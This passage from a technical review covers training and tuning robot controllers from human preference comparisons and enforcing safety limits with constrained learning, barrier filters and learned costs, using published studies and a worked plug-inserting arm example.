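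DPO may have done poorly because the team kept the version of each policy from the point in training with the largest gap between the log-ratios of preferred and rejected demonstrations. That gap can keep growing while both kinds of demonstration become less likely, so it is safer to plot the two log-ratios separately and stop training if the preferred one falls well below zero.

| Method | Source of the comparisons | Where the policy ran | New rollouts during training |
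|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPRO | An operator's corrections of failing runs | Physical robot | Every round |
| GRAPE | The policy's own rollouts, ranked by computed costs | Simulator and physical robot | Yes |
| PrefPI | The policy's own rollouts, with the best selected | Simulator and physical robot | Every round |
| RKO | Demonstrations of wanted and unwanted styles | Physical robot | Some, for takeovers |

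### Savings and losses

Training directly on preference pairs most clearly saves the trial and error of optimising a policy against a learned reward. In simulation, Rho and colleagues compared PrefPI with FDPP, which trains the policy against a reward model. With the same number of labels, FDPP needed about twice as many rollouts. PrefPI changed the robot's behaviour more on two of three tasks. On the third, FDPP changed it more and had a higher success rate.

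FDPP did much worse when the aim was only to succeed more often at a task the policy could already do half the time. Rho and colleagues suggest that 50 labelled rollouts per round were too few to train an accurate reward model. In that experiment, repeatedly imitating the successful rollouts worked about as well as PrefPI, and slightly better on two of the three tasks, so a team should try that first if good runs are already common.

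DPO itself was also unstable in these tests. Training reduced the loss by making rejected actions less likely instead of making preferred ones more likely, until Rho and colleagues limited how much the loss could fall that way. Even with this limit, DPO changed the robot's behaviour less than PrefPI did. Leaving out the reward model removes one possible source of failure, but the loss still needs careful tuning.

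The main drawback of training a policy directly from preferences is that it leaves the team with no separate reward model to reuse. A reward model can score logged steps that nobody compared, as OPRL's does, train a second policy for a different arm, or rank later rollouts. In principle, the log-ratio between the trained and reference policies can serve as a reward, but it depends on the choice of reference policy, and in DPO's derivation it can compare only actions taken from the same state. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well such a policy would handle unfamiliar situations compared with one trained on an explicit reward function.

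Training a policy directly from preference pairs produces no reward model, but keeping the labelled pairs costs almost nothing and lets anyone fit one later. That model's usefulness depends on what the pairs compared. FlowPRO's pairs all compared a failure with a correction, so a reward model trained on them would learn to recognise a jammed plug but might not be able to rank two successful insertions by how gentle they were.

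## Tuning an existing controller by comparison

A factory may not need to train a policy if its plug arm already has a controller that works. These controllers usually have a few adjustable numbers, such as how fast the arm pushes or how stiffly it resists sideways forces. An optimiser can set these numbers if somebody writes a score for it to maximise, but *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out that this sometimes only shifts the work from tuning the controller to tuning the score.

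Preferential Bayesian optimisation replaces the score with a person who compares the robot's behaviour under different settings. It works like this:

1. A surrogate model estimates how much the person would like each setting, and how uncertain that estimate is.
2. A selection rule uses the surrogate to choose the next setting.
3. The robot runs with that setting.
4. The person compares the run with an earlier one, the software updates the surrogate, and the cycle repeats.

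The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings get similar scores. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, relate the scores to the answers with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ))

Here f is the hidden score, σ is the random variation in how the person judges a single run, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Their selection rule picks the setting that maximises the expected score of the better of the two runs in the next comparison.

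### One setting and five comparisons

Suppose the plug arm pushes at 40 mm/s, and its owner wants to know whether another speed would be better. The candidates are nine speeds from 5 to 45 mm/s in steps of 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example replaces the Gaussian process with a list of nine probabilities, one for each speed. Exactly one speed is ideal, and all nine are equally likely at first. When comparing two speeds, the owner prefers the one closer to the ideal, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and picks at random if both are equally close.

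On average, 40 mm/s is 16 mm/s away from the ideal speed. The software tries 15 mm/s first because the closer of 15 and 40 is 5.6 mm/s away from the ideal on average, which is less than with any other choice. The owner prefers 15. The software multiplies the probability of every ideal speed that fits this answer by 0.9 and the other probabilities by 0.1, then rescales them all to add up to 1. In later rounds, if an ideal speed lies exactly halfway between the two speeds being compared, the software multiplies its probability by 0.5.

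| Comparison | Speed chosen by the software | Compared with | Owner prefers | Most probable ideal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 mm/s | 40 mm/s | 15 mm/s | 5 to 25 mm/s, 18% each |
| 2 | 25 mm/s | 15 mm/s | 25 mm/s | 25 mm/s, 43% |
| 3 | 20 mm/s | 25 mm/s | 25 mm/s | 25 mm/s, 65% |
| 4 | 40 mm/s | 25 mm/s | 25 mm/s | 25 mm/s, 80% |
| 5 | 30 mm/s | 25 mm/s | 25 mm/s | 25 mm/s, 90% |

The software returns to 40 mm/s in the fourth comparison because there is still a 29% chance that the ideal is 30 mm/s or faster. The owner can watch the first recording, so the arm doesn't have to run again. It runs at only five speeds, which takes just over four minutes with 30-second resets. A Gaussian process would probably need more comparisons because it doesn't assume that the owner's preference declines evenly on either side of a single ideal speed.

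### GLISp and predictive controllers

Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, introduced a method without a Gaussian process, later named GLISp. Its surrogate is a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each setting tried so far. The software adjusts the height of the bumps until the surrogate ranks the settings as the person did, and allows some violations in case the answers contradict each other. It then tries the setting with the lowest value of

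estimated cost / range of estimated costs − δ × novelty

Novelty is zero at settings already tried and grows with distance from them, and δ sets how much the search explores. Bemporad and Piga call the method superior to preferential Bayesian optimisation in their abstract, but in their introduction they describe its performance as "similar and sometimes better". The method also takes less computation.

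In *Preference-based MPC calibration*, Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) used GLISp to tune model predictive controllers, which repeatedly simulate the near future and choose the commands with the best predicted results. They tuned three parameters for a simulated chemical reactor and five for a simulated car overtaking another. Each case took 50 experiments, ten of them with random settings, and 49 comparisons.

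On the reactor, GLISp did about as well as an automatic search that used a hand-written score and also ran 50 experiments. The team needed several extra attempts to write that score. For the car, they never found a score that worked, but the comparisons led to satisfactory driving. The first author made all the comparisons, following written guidelines, so the study doesn't show how well GLISp works for other people. The best sampling time found for the car was the shortest allowed, so the best setting may lie outside the range searched.

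### Tuning an exoskeleton to its wearer

Comfort is a natural target for comparisons because it is hard to measure. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller et al., 2019) tuned a walking exoskeleton from wearers' preferences and also recorded how much energy they used. Their energy use gave no information about their preferences, because the exoskeleton does the walking.

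Their method, CoSpar, selects settings by Thompson sampling. It randomly draws one score function that is plausible given the answers so far, and runs the setting with the highest score under that function. The wearer compares each gait with the previous one, because people had trouble remembering more than two, and can also ask for a longer or shorter step.

Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, chosen from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. They then walked with three step lengths that the model had rated high, medium and low, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them in the same order as the model, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. Because the ratings were so far apart, the test shows that CoSpar found a good region, but not necessarily the best step length. One person also tuned step length together with duration, and then with width, and the rankings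 again matched the model's.

CoSpar updates its estimate for every combination of settings, which becomes impractical as parameters are added. Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced LineCoSpar, which draws a random line through the current best guess and considers only points on that line and settings that already appear in the feedback.

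Six able-bodied newcomers used LineCoSpar to tune six parameters over 30 trials. A session took about two hours, half of which was setup. Each person then compared the gait the model ranked highest with four random ones. Four people preferred the top-ranked gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. That is 20 of 24 comparisons, but beating a random gait is a fairly easy test, and the search seems to have failed for the last person.

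Their tastes also differed. A formula that rewards keeping the body's weight centred over the feet predicted all of one person's choices but only 38% of another's, so a single comfort score would not have suited both.

ROIAL, from Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, maps a person's preferences across the whole range instead of looking only for the best gait. Doing so could expose people to many unpleasant gaits, so they also rate each one as very bad, bad, neutral or good. The software considers only settings where

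predicted score + λ × uncertainty > threshold for "very bad"

Suppose the threshold is 0 and a gait has a predicted score of −0.2 with an uncertainty of 1. With λ at 0.45, the value the team used on the exoskeleton, the total is 0.25 and the software may try the gait. With λ at −0.45, the total is −0.65 and it won't. At the exoskeleton setting, ROIAL therefore avoids gaits whose predicted scores are low and fairly certain, but may try unfamiliar gaits predicted to fall slightly below the threshold.

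Three able-bodied people each tried 40 of 1,750 possible gaits, 30 to train the model and 10 to test it. Most predictions were within one category of the person's rating. But the test left out gaits the model predicted would be very bad, so always predicting "neutral" would also have been within one category of every bad, neutral or good rating. Li and colleagues report that the ratings were noisy. They used only four categories, partly because more would have taken more mental effort.

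### Tuning a safety margin

In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) combined LineCoSpar with ROIAL's way of avoiding bad settings to tune a four-legged robot's control barrier function, a rule that keeps the robot's state within a safe set. Engineers can make this rule allow for sensor errors and disturbances, but assuming the worst case for each makes the robot overly cautious. In the team's method, a person compares runs for performance and labels each setting safe or unsafe. The team demonstrated the method in simulation, in a laboratory and outdoors.

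In a separate test on artificial score functions, this safety-aware version tried fewer unsafe settings than plain LineCoSpar, with little loss of accuracy. However, Cosner and colleagues treat an "unsafe" setting as undesirable, not catastrophic, and the software may still try one. The person also judges only what happened during the trials, so if the robot never meets a strong disturbance, a small safety margin can look better than a large one.

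### Newer methods and physical trials

Standard preferential optimisation doesn't distinguish a crash from a run that was merely worse. In *C-GLISp* (2021), the person reports whether each experiment was feasible and satisfactory, and the algorithm learns to predict both. Its main application was again a driving controller.

Menn and colleagues' CrashPBO handles crashes without a second model. If a setting crashes after five successful runs, the software adds five comparisons in which the crashed setting loses to each of the successful ones. On artificial test functions, this cut the share of experiments that crashed from 30% to 11% when the software compared each new setting with the best so far. When both settings in each comparison were new, the share fell only from 18% to 12%.

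The researchers then tested CrashPBO on three physical robots. Three laboratory members each used 15 trials to tune two timing parameters for a quadcopter's backflip. One ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. Each had two or three crashes. A typical crashed trial took 75 seconds, compared with 25 for a successful one, and each person's trials took about ten minutes in total.

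The second robot had to swing a pendulum upright and had three parameters to tune. It failed in 4 of 20 trials with CrashPBO, 8 with the same method without crash reports and 9 with random settings. With a weight attached to the pendulum, it failed 6, 8 and 12 times, respectively. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, though the three methods ranked the same both times. On the third robot, a self-balancing unicycle, a person tuned four parameters for two driving tasks. Each task took 20 experiments but produced only 15 decisions, because the person sometimes had to rerun the best setting to remember how it felt.

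Other recent work combines the person's answers with sensor data. *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (2025) does this for a simulated vehicle, and *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) uses comparisons and numerical data in one surrogate model. For the plug arm, this could mean measuring contact force directly and asking the owner only about what the sensors can't measure.

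### Why real trials are affordable

| Study | System | People | Parameters | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Simulated reactor and car | 1 | 3 and 5 | 50 per system |
| CoSpar | Exoskeleton | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| LineCoSpar | Exoskeleton | 6 | 6 | 30, plus 6 for validation |
| ROIAL | Exoskeleton | 3 | 4 | 40, including 10 for validation |
| CrashPBO | Quadcopter | 3 | 2 | 15 |
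| CrashPBO | Pendulum | Apparently 1 | 3 | 20 per setup |
| CrashPBO | Unicycle robot | Apparently 1 | 4 | 20 per task |

With so few parameters, a few answers can narrow the search considerably. In principle, 20 error-free answers are enough to identify one of a million combinations. Nearby settings also tend to feel alike, so the search can stop at one that is close to the best.

The controller's structure also limits how badly a trial can go. The exoskeleton's gaits came from a library computed in advance to be dynamically stable, so a poor setting was more likely to be uncomfortable than to cause a fall. But this protection depends on the controller and the range of settings, and the quadcopter crashed even though it had only two timings to adjust.

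Exoskeleton wearers can also feel jolts that a camera might miss, while the owner of the plug arm has to rely on a force reading. In the LineCoSpar study, wearers could start and stop each walk themselves and repeat a gait before answering.

### Where tuning stops working

Adding parameters makes the search harder even when the software can handle the computation. Menn and colleagues allowed ten experiments per parameter in their artificial tests. At that rate, 50 parameters would take 500 trials, or about seven hours on the plug arm, with a person judging throughout. A neural network with 100,000 weights would take a million trials. LineCoSpar reduces the computation in each search step, but the random line it searches along is less likely to pass near a much better setting when there are 50 parameters than when there are only a few.

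The surrogate also assumes that preferences stay fixed. Someone new to an exoskeleton may dislike long steps in the third trial and like them by the thirtieth, but the model normally gives both answers equal weight. Tucker and colleagues mention changing preferences as a problem for future work on LineCoSpar. CoSpar's model allows for more random error in some answers than in others, so it could give older answers less weight. Repeating an early comparison near the end would at least show whether the person's preference has changed.

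Fatigue has a similar effect, because tired people answer less consistently. An hour in an exoskeleton is also physically harder than annotating videos, because the wearer's body is part of every trial. The participants in these exoskeleton studies were all able-bodied, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences.

Comparisons cannot screen out settings that are unsafe to try even once, because the person can reject a setting only after the robot has run it. CrashPBO assumes that the robot can recover from every crash, and it needs at least one successful run in the first comparison. Safe Bayesian optimisation tries only settings predicted to satisfy a measured limit. In Menn and colleagues' tests, one such method, SafeOpt, had few crashes when its assumptions about the score function were correct, but the settings it found were no better than those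 from random search. When those assumptions were wrong, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. The engineer should remove any plug speed that could break the arm from the range before the search begins.

### Tens of comparisons beside thousands

Menn and colleagues' users each tuned a quadcopter's backflip in 15 trials, while Merk and colleagues used 1,000 labels to teach a drone powerloops. This difference is weak evidence of which learning algorithm is more efficient, because the tasks were different. Engineers had already written a controller that could do the backflip, so only two timings were left to choose, whereas Merk and colleagues' policy had to learn the whole manoeuvre.

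The number of unknowns explains much more, as it did for CRED's six answers per task. The exoskeleton studies also collected feedback other than comparisons. LineCoSpar's users could suggest a change after each of their 30 trials, and naming a parameter, a direction and an amount gives more information than choosing between two gaits.

The comparison is fair for a team that already has a suitable controller and wants to improve its behaviour. For that team, tuning takes far fewer labels and much less robot time than training a policy. A team without a controller would also have to build one, which could easily be more work than a few hours of labelling.

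Tuning also can't produce behaviour that the controller lacks. If the plug arm's controller only pushes forward, no speed or stiffness setting will make it wiggle a jammed plug loose. When 20 or 30 trials spread across the range of settings all fail in the same way, an engineer has to add the missing movement or train a policy that can learn it.

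## Setting safety limits

A policy trained on preferences can still do things that everyone involved would want to rule out. A preference label records which of two clips is better, but not whether either is acceptable. If both clips show the arm slamming the plug, the annotator picks the gentler slam and training raises its score. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so no particular score marks the point where behaviour becomes unacceptable.

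A score also lets one quality make up for another. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.1 points per step and 3 points for knocking the socket's housing. Going round the housing takes 40 extra steps, which loses 4 points, so the highest-scoring policy knocks it every time. A larger penalty only increases the number of steps a knock has to save before it raises the score, whereas a safety constraint has to hold whatever the score is.

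### Hazards missing from the clips

Annotators can reject a hazard only if it appears in the clips they compare. A set of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 clips, and if each clip independently has probability p of showing a hazard, the chance that none does is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 13.5% for a hazard that appears in one clip in 1,000 on average, and 82% for one that appears in one in 10,000. If each clip comes from a different attempt, and the arm assembles 40 parts an hour for eight hours a day, the rarer hazard will occur about once every 31 working days.

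Clips from the same attempt are not independent. Suppose the 2,000 clips come from 200 attempts, and the hazard depends on something that stays the same throughout an attempt, such as a bent pin. The chance of missing a hazard that affects one attempt in 1,000 is then also 82%.

Labelling more clips is a slow way to catch rare hazards. If a hazard appears in one of every 10,000 clips, a 95% chance of seeing it even once requires about 30,000 independent clips, or 15,000 pairs, which take 29 hours to label at seven seconds per pair. That single clip would probably change the reward model very little. Choosing more informative pairs doesn't help if the hazard isn't in the recordings. But engineers know about many hazards before anyone has recorded them, and can write limits for those directly.

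### A limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward for the task and adds a separate cost function for harm. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, note that designers often prefer this to the arduous work of modifying the reward. For the plug, the cost might be 1 for a slam and 0 for everything else. Training then looks for the policy that solves

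maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where r is the reward, c is the cost and d is the budget. A common algorithm gives the cost a weight η, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy to maximise return − η × cost. After each batch of rollouts, it updates the weight:

η ← max(0, η + α(average cost − d))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty grows when the average cost is over budget and shrinks when it is under. The engineer no longer has to guess the right weight, but must supply the budget and a cost function that software can evaluate on every rollout.

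The main weakness is that the budget applies to an average. Without discounting, a budget of 0.01 allows one slam in 100 insertions, or 50 in 5,000. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a slam at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so the same budget allows one in 37 insertions. The average is also the same for one accident with a cost of 100 as for 100 accidents with a cost of 1 each.

The policy can also exceed the budget while it is learning. Under the original plug reward, a slam returns 7 and a careful insertion returns 3, so slamming scores higher until η exceeds 4. Suppose η starts at 0, α is 0.05, and the arm slams the plug in all 16 attempts between updates. Each update adds 0.0495 to η, so it takes 81 updates, or nearly 1,300 slams, before careful insertion scores higher. A higher starting weight would shorten this phase, but the arm would still have to cause some slams to learn which movements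 lead to them. This kind of learning therefore belongs in a simulator unless something else blocks the dangerous actions.

### Changing an action before the robot carries it out

A control barrier function can block dangerous actions one at a time. The engineer writes a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside a safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Every action must then satisfy

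rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is now a positive constant chosen by the engineer. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes. If the action satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it substitutes the closest action that does.

Suppose the gripper is moving towards a metal clamp at v = 0.4 m/s and can brake at b = 2 m/s². It needs v²/(2b), or 4 cm, to stop. A suitable barrier function is the distance left over after stopping:

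h = distance − v²/(2b)

If u is the gripper's acceleration towards the clamp, h changes at the rate −v − vu/b. Substituting this into the condition gives u ≤ b(αh/v − 1). The table shows this limit on u for α = 5 per second.

| Distance to clamp | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cm | 10 cm | 0.5 m/s² |
| 12 cm | 8 cm | 0 |
| 10 cm | 6 cm | −0.5 m/s² |
| 6 cm | 2 cm | −1.5 m/s² |
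| 4 cm | 0 cm | −2 m/s², full braking |

If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 10 cm, the filter makes the gripper brake at 0.5 m/s² instead. If the policy already commands harder braking than that, the filter does nothing.

This protection depends on accurate measurements and an accurate model. If a heavier gripper can brake at only 1 m/s², it hits the clamp at 0.28 m/s in the situation in the last row. If the camera doesn't detect the clamp, the filter cannot calculate h for it.

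Contact is harder to handle because the plug has to touch the socket. A limit of 20 newtons would separate the tight insertion, which needs 15, from the slam at 40, but the filter may act too late to enforce it. Suppose the force rises by 10 newtons for every millimetre the arm pushes against something rigid. At 40 mm/s, the arm moves 4 mm between decisions, so the force can go from zero to 40 newtons before the filter acts again. The engineer can limit the speed near the socket to less than 20 mm/s, or put the force limit in a lower-level controller. If that controller checks the force 1,000 times a second, the force rises by only 0.4 newtons between checks at 40 mm/s.

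### A humanoid that trained with a filter

A filter that runs on the real robot needs a good estimate of the robot's state at every moment, which is hard to get for a walking humanoid with noisy sensors. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore used the filter only during training in simulation, hoping the policy would learn to behave safely without it.

In their simplest case, the policy chooses a velocity v. When v breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with

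v + ((−αh − ∇h·v) / ‖∇h‖²) ∇h

where ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest. If h is the distance to an obstacle, this removes only the excess speed towards it. With an obstacle 10 cm ahead and α at 2 per second, the robot may approach at 20 cm/s. If the policy proposes 30 cm/s forwards and 10 cm/s sideways, the filter reduces the forward speed to 20 and leaves the sideways speed alone.

CBF-RL also subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. The penalty depends on how badly the proposed action broke the condition and how much the filter changed the action. Yang and colleagues tested the filter and the penalty separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a flat area with obstacles. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random layouts.

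| Used in training | Success with the filter still running | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no safety measures. The filter had corrected the policy's bad actions throughout training, so training did little to improve them. A team that trains with a filter and later switches it off, perhaps to save computing time, could therefore end up with a more dangerous robot than if the team had never used one.

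The penalty seems to account for most of the safe behaviour that remained without the filter, since 92.7% and 91.9% are too close to tell apart. Adding the filter prevented collisions during training, and it helped more when random disturbances affected the robot's motion (91.7% compared with 87.6%). Even the best policy failed about 7% of the time without its filter and 1% with it, so a robot that can run the filter reliably should keep it.

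Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid on 4,096 simulated copies and transferred them to the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when the operator told it to walk into them. It also climbed indoor and outdoor stairs without seeing them. For the stairs, h was the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. The robot climbed 30 cm steps, while a policy trained without the changes stumbled on them. However, the changes also included rewards for foot height and contact force, so the barrier may not explain all of the improvement. These were also demonstrations, with no count of attempts or failures.

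The paper proves that the condition carries over from continuous motion to a simulator with sufficiently short time steps, typically 0.01 seconds or less. The plug arm's time steps are 0.1 seconds, ten times the top of that range. The proof covers only actions that have passed through a filter, so it gives no guarantee for a policy running without one.

### Practising near obstacles in a video model

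Barrier functions need the positions of obstacles, which a VLA working from camera images doesn't calculate. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a way to train a VLA with a learned cost, using a world model that predicts video:

1. The policy proposes 16 sequences of actions from the same starting image.
2. The world model predicts the video that each sequence would produce, eight control steps at a time.
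3. One network judges from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding. Another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step.
4. The software averages the 16 riskiest steps in each sequence to get its cost.
5. Training favours sequences with high success scores and low costs. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight of the cost to keep its average below 0.2.

The team trained the second network only on simulated collisions. For each group of four tasks, they used 1,500 simulated rollouts, half of which included collisions. To adapt the system to a real arm, they added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

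The table shows results on simulated tabletop tasks with an obstacle near the target. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision | Share of completions that were collision-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% | 75% |
| The same policy with a barrier filter (AEGIS) | 32.4% | 28.5% | 88% |
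| Constrained learning without a world model (SafeVLA) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 83% |
| World model without a safety cost (WMPO) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 74% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 83% |

SafeDojo completed the most tasks safely. It beat SafeVLA by finishing more tasks, as both had the same share of completions without a collision. The barrier filter had the highest share of collision-free completions but prevented the arm from finishing many tasks. When the obstacles were farther from the target, in positions the policies hadn't trained on, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were nearly equal at 49.6% and 49.5%.

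On a real Franka arm, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts at five tasks, and 70% without a collision. These were the best averages of the methods tested, but the paper warns that the number of trials was modest.

The budget of 0.2 is also loose enough to allow predicted contact. If the network predicts contact with an obstacle with probability 1 in three of 16 steps and 0 in the others, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within budget. The final policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, but *SafeDojo* notes that this does not establish that the robot meets the constraint in deployment. The collision labels are also yes or no, so a careful insertion and a slam would both count as contact.

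### Limits learned from people

Some limits are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as how aggressively a car may drive in traffic. People can teach these limits through labels if the interface asks about safety separately from quality, as some controller-tuning studies do. After choosing the better of two clips, the annotator says, for each clip, whether the robot did anything it should never do. This distinguishes a dangerous insertion from a merely clumsy one.

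Chirra and colleagues' method, RLSF, learns a cost function from such answers. The annotator marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The software then copies that label to every step in the segment and trains a network to predict the labels. With enough data, the network's estimate for a step approaches

P(safe) = safe segments containing the step / all segments containing the step

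Suppose a normal approach to the socket appears in 700 safe segments and 100 unsafe ones. Its estimate is 0.875, so the software gives it a cost of 0. Hard contact appears only in unsafe segments, so its estimate is 0 and its cost is 1. Lifting the arm away after a slam is harmless, but it might appear in 5 safe segments and 60 unsafe ones, so its estimate is 0.08 and its cost is also 1. With correct labels, the method can therefore mistake safe steps for unsafe ones, but not the reverse.

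Chirra and colleagues use this to prove that a policy that stays within budget under the learned cost also does so under the true cost. The proof assumes that the labelled data cover every state, so it doesn't apply to hazards nobody recorded. It also fails if the annotator overlooks a slam.

The method shows the annotator only rollouts that contain enough unfamiliar states. In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, it came within about 80% of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost. A script gave all the feedback, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real people would be less consistent. Labels for whole episodes were enough on some tasks, but tasks with driving or small obstacles needed a label for every step. Labelling all 200 steps of a 20-second plug attempt would take a person far too long. *TraCeS* (2025) also addresses the problem of identifying which steps caused a violation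 when labels cover whole trajectories.

A separate cost function has the advantage that it can be reused to train a new policy. In one test, Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple simulated robot and used it, without new labels, to train another with a different body. The second robot broke the limit in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained on the true cost, though it also earned less reward. The plug arm's owner could reuse a cost for slams after replacing the arm, provided the cost depends on contact force and not on the old arm's joint angles.

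### Bounds on performance when preferences are uncertain

A few comparisons are usually consistent with many reward functions, and a policy can look good under most of them and terrible under the rest. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, make this visible. Their method, Bayesian REX, works like this:

1. A network learns to describe each state with 64 numbers, called features.
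2. The reward is a weighted sum of those features. Software draws many thousands of sets of weights, choosing sets more often if they explain the preferences well.
3. Running a policy shows how much of each feature it accumulates on average. Multiplying these totals by each set of weights gives one predicted return per set.
4. The software sorts the predicted returns and reports the fifth percentile, which 95% of them exceed.

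Suppose hovering in front of the socket returns 10 under 90% of the plausible reward functions and −50 under the other 10%, while a careful insertion returns 3 under all of them. Hovering has the higher average return, at 4, but its fifth-percentile return is −50, compared with 3 for the careful insertion.

Drawing 100,000 sets of weights took about five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues then tested the bounds on Atari games, using 12 ranked demonstrations per game.

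| Game and policy | Average predicted return | Fifth percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest of four trained policies | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider, strongest of the four | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest of four trained policies | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

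In Beam Rider, the average ranked doing nothing first because that policy survived until the emulator timed out and collected a small reward at every step, but the fifth percentile revealed that it was a poor policy. In Breakout, however, the fifth-percentile bound placed doing nothing above the weakest trained policy and made the best policy look the most dangerous. The demonstrations were all poor, so they gave little evidence about how to value skilled play. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked rollout each from the best policy and the do-nothing policy, the bounds became 289 and −13.5, respectively.

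A low bound is a good reason to inspect a policy and collect a comparison that includes it, but a high bound is weaker evidence that the policy is safe, because the features may leave out something important, such as contact force. Calculating the bound also requires running the policy, in a simulator or on the robot, so it cannot protect the first real trial unless the simulator is accurate. The bound applies to the total return, which may still be high for a run that includes an accident.

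### Preference pairs from measured clearance

When the hazard is a collision, software can measure how close the robot came to one and use that to choose the preferred example. *NeurRAFT* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a planner for robot arms, which takes 3D points from depth cameras and generates a whole path from the arm's current position to a goal. The planner first learns to imitate successful paths, which contain no examples of what to avoid.

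Tian and colleagues then had the planner generate several paths for each training problem. For each path, they calculated the smallest gap between the arm and any obstacle, with a negative value for a path that passes through one. They used the path with the largest gap as the preferred example and the path with the smallest gap as the rejected one. They discarded pairs whose gaps differed by less than 1 cm and trained on the rest with the DPO loss, while keeping an imitation loss on the original paths. This needed no human labels or robot trials, but it required a simulator with the exact shape of every obstacle.

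On the hardest set of test problems, the share of single paths that succeeded rose from 62.5% to 76.9%. Further imitation training on the same problems made almost no difference, so the improvement seems to come from the comparisons. With several paths to choose from, success rose from 89.4% to 93.6%. The team also tested the planner on more than 500 problems with a real Franka arm. The table shows the average success rates for two versions of the planner, each trained on a different collection of expert paths.

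| Expert paths from | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Global planner | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Hybrid planner | 73.8% | 86.8% |

Clearance suits comparisons because a simulator can measure it accurately. But training on these pairs only makes collisions less likely, and about one in seven real-world problems still ended in failure. NeurRAFT also checks its candidate paths against the obstacles the cameras can see. If every path collides, it selects the one with the shallowest collision. That may be reasonable on a benchmark, but a physical arm should stay still. Tian and colleagues assume that nothing in the scene moves, so a person who reaches in after planning needs separate protection.

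### Succeeding and succeeding safely

Most robot benchmarks would not reveal these problems, because they record only whether the robot finished the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs of 24 VLAs against limits on contact force, tilting, dropping, joint torque and disturbing other objects. The limits come from standards, hardware specifications and similar references rather than the policies' own behaviour. For example, contact force must stay below 200 newtons, and an object the robot isn't supposed to move may shift by at most 5 mm. A limit applies only where it makes sense for the task, so the robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

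On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but each broke at least one limit in 18 to 28% of its runs. On RoboCasa-365, which simulates kitchens, 38 to 56% of each policy's successful runs were unsafe. The policy with the highest success rate there, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine for safety. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a limit. Fan and colleagues note that such a result may indicate a problem with the task or the limit rather than the policies.

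They also measured how far each run exceeded a limit, because 201 newtons and 500 newtons both break a 200-newton limit. This changed the ranking again. In the kitchens, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes but the most severe violations on average.

Annotators would struggle to see many of these violations. In a typical run that exceeded a force limit, the force stayed too high for no more than 200 milliseconds at a time. A judge that sees three frames from each clip, like the one in PLARE, would almost certainly miss a violation that short.

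The measurements can supply better labels. Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 1,600 times on one group of LIBERO tasks and built 607 pairs, each with a safe success and an unsafe one from the same starting position. Success labels could not have separated the two. After training on these pairs with a version of DPO, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, the best of which reached 94.5%. Average success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. This is a useful improvement for a few hundred automatic labels, but about 9% of runs still broke a limit.

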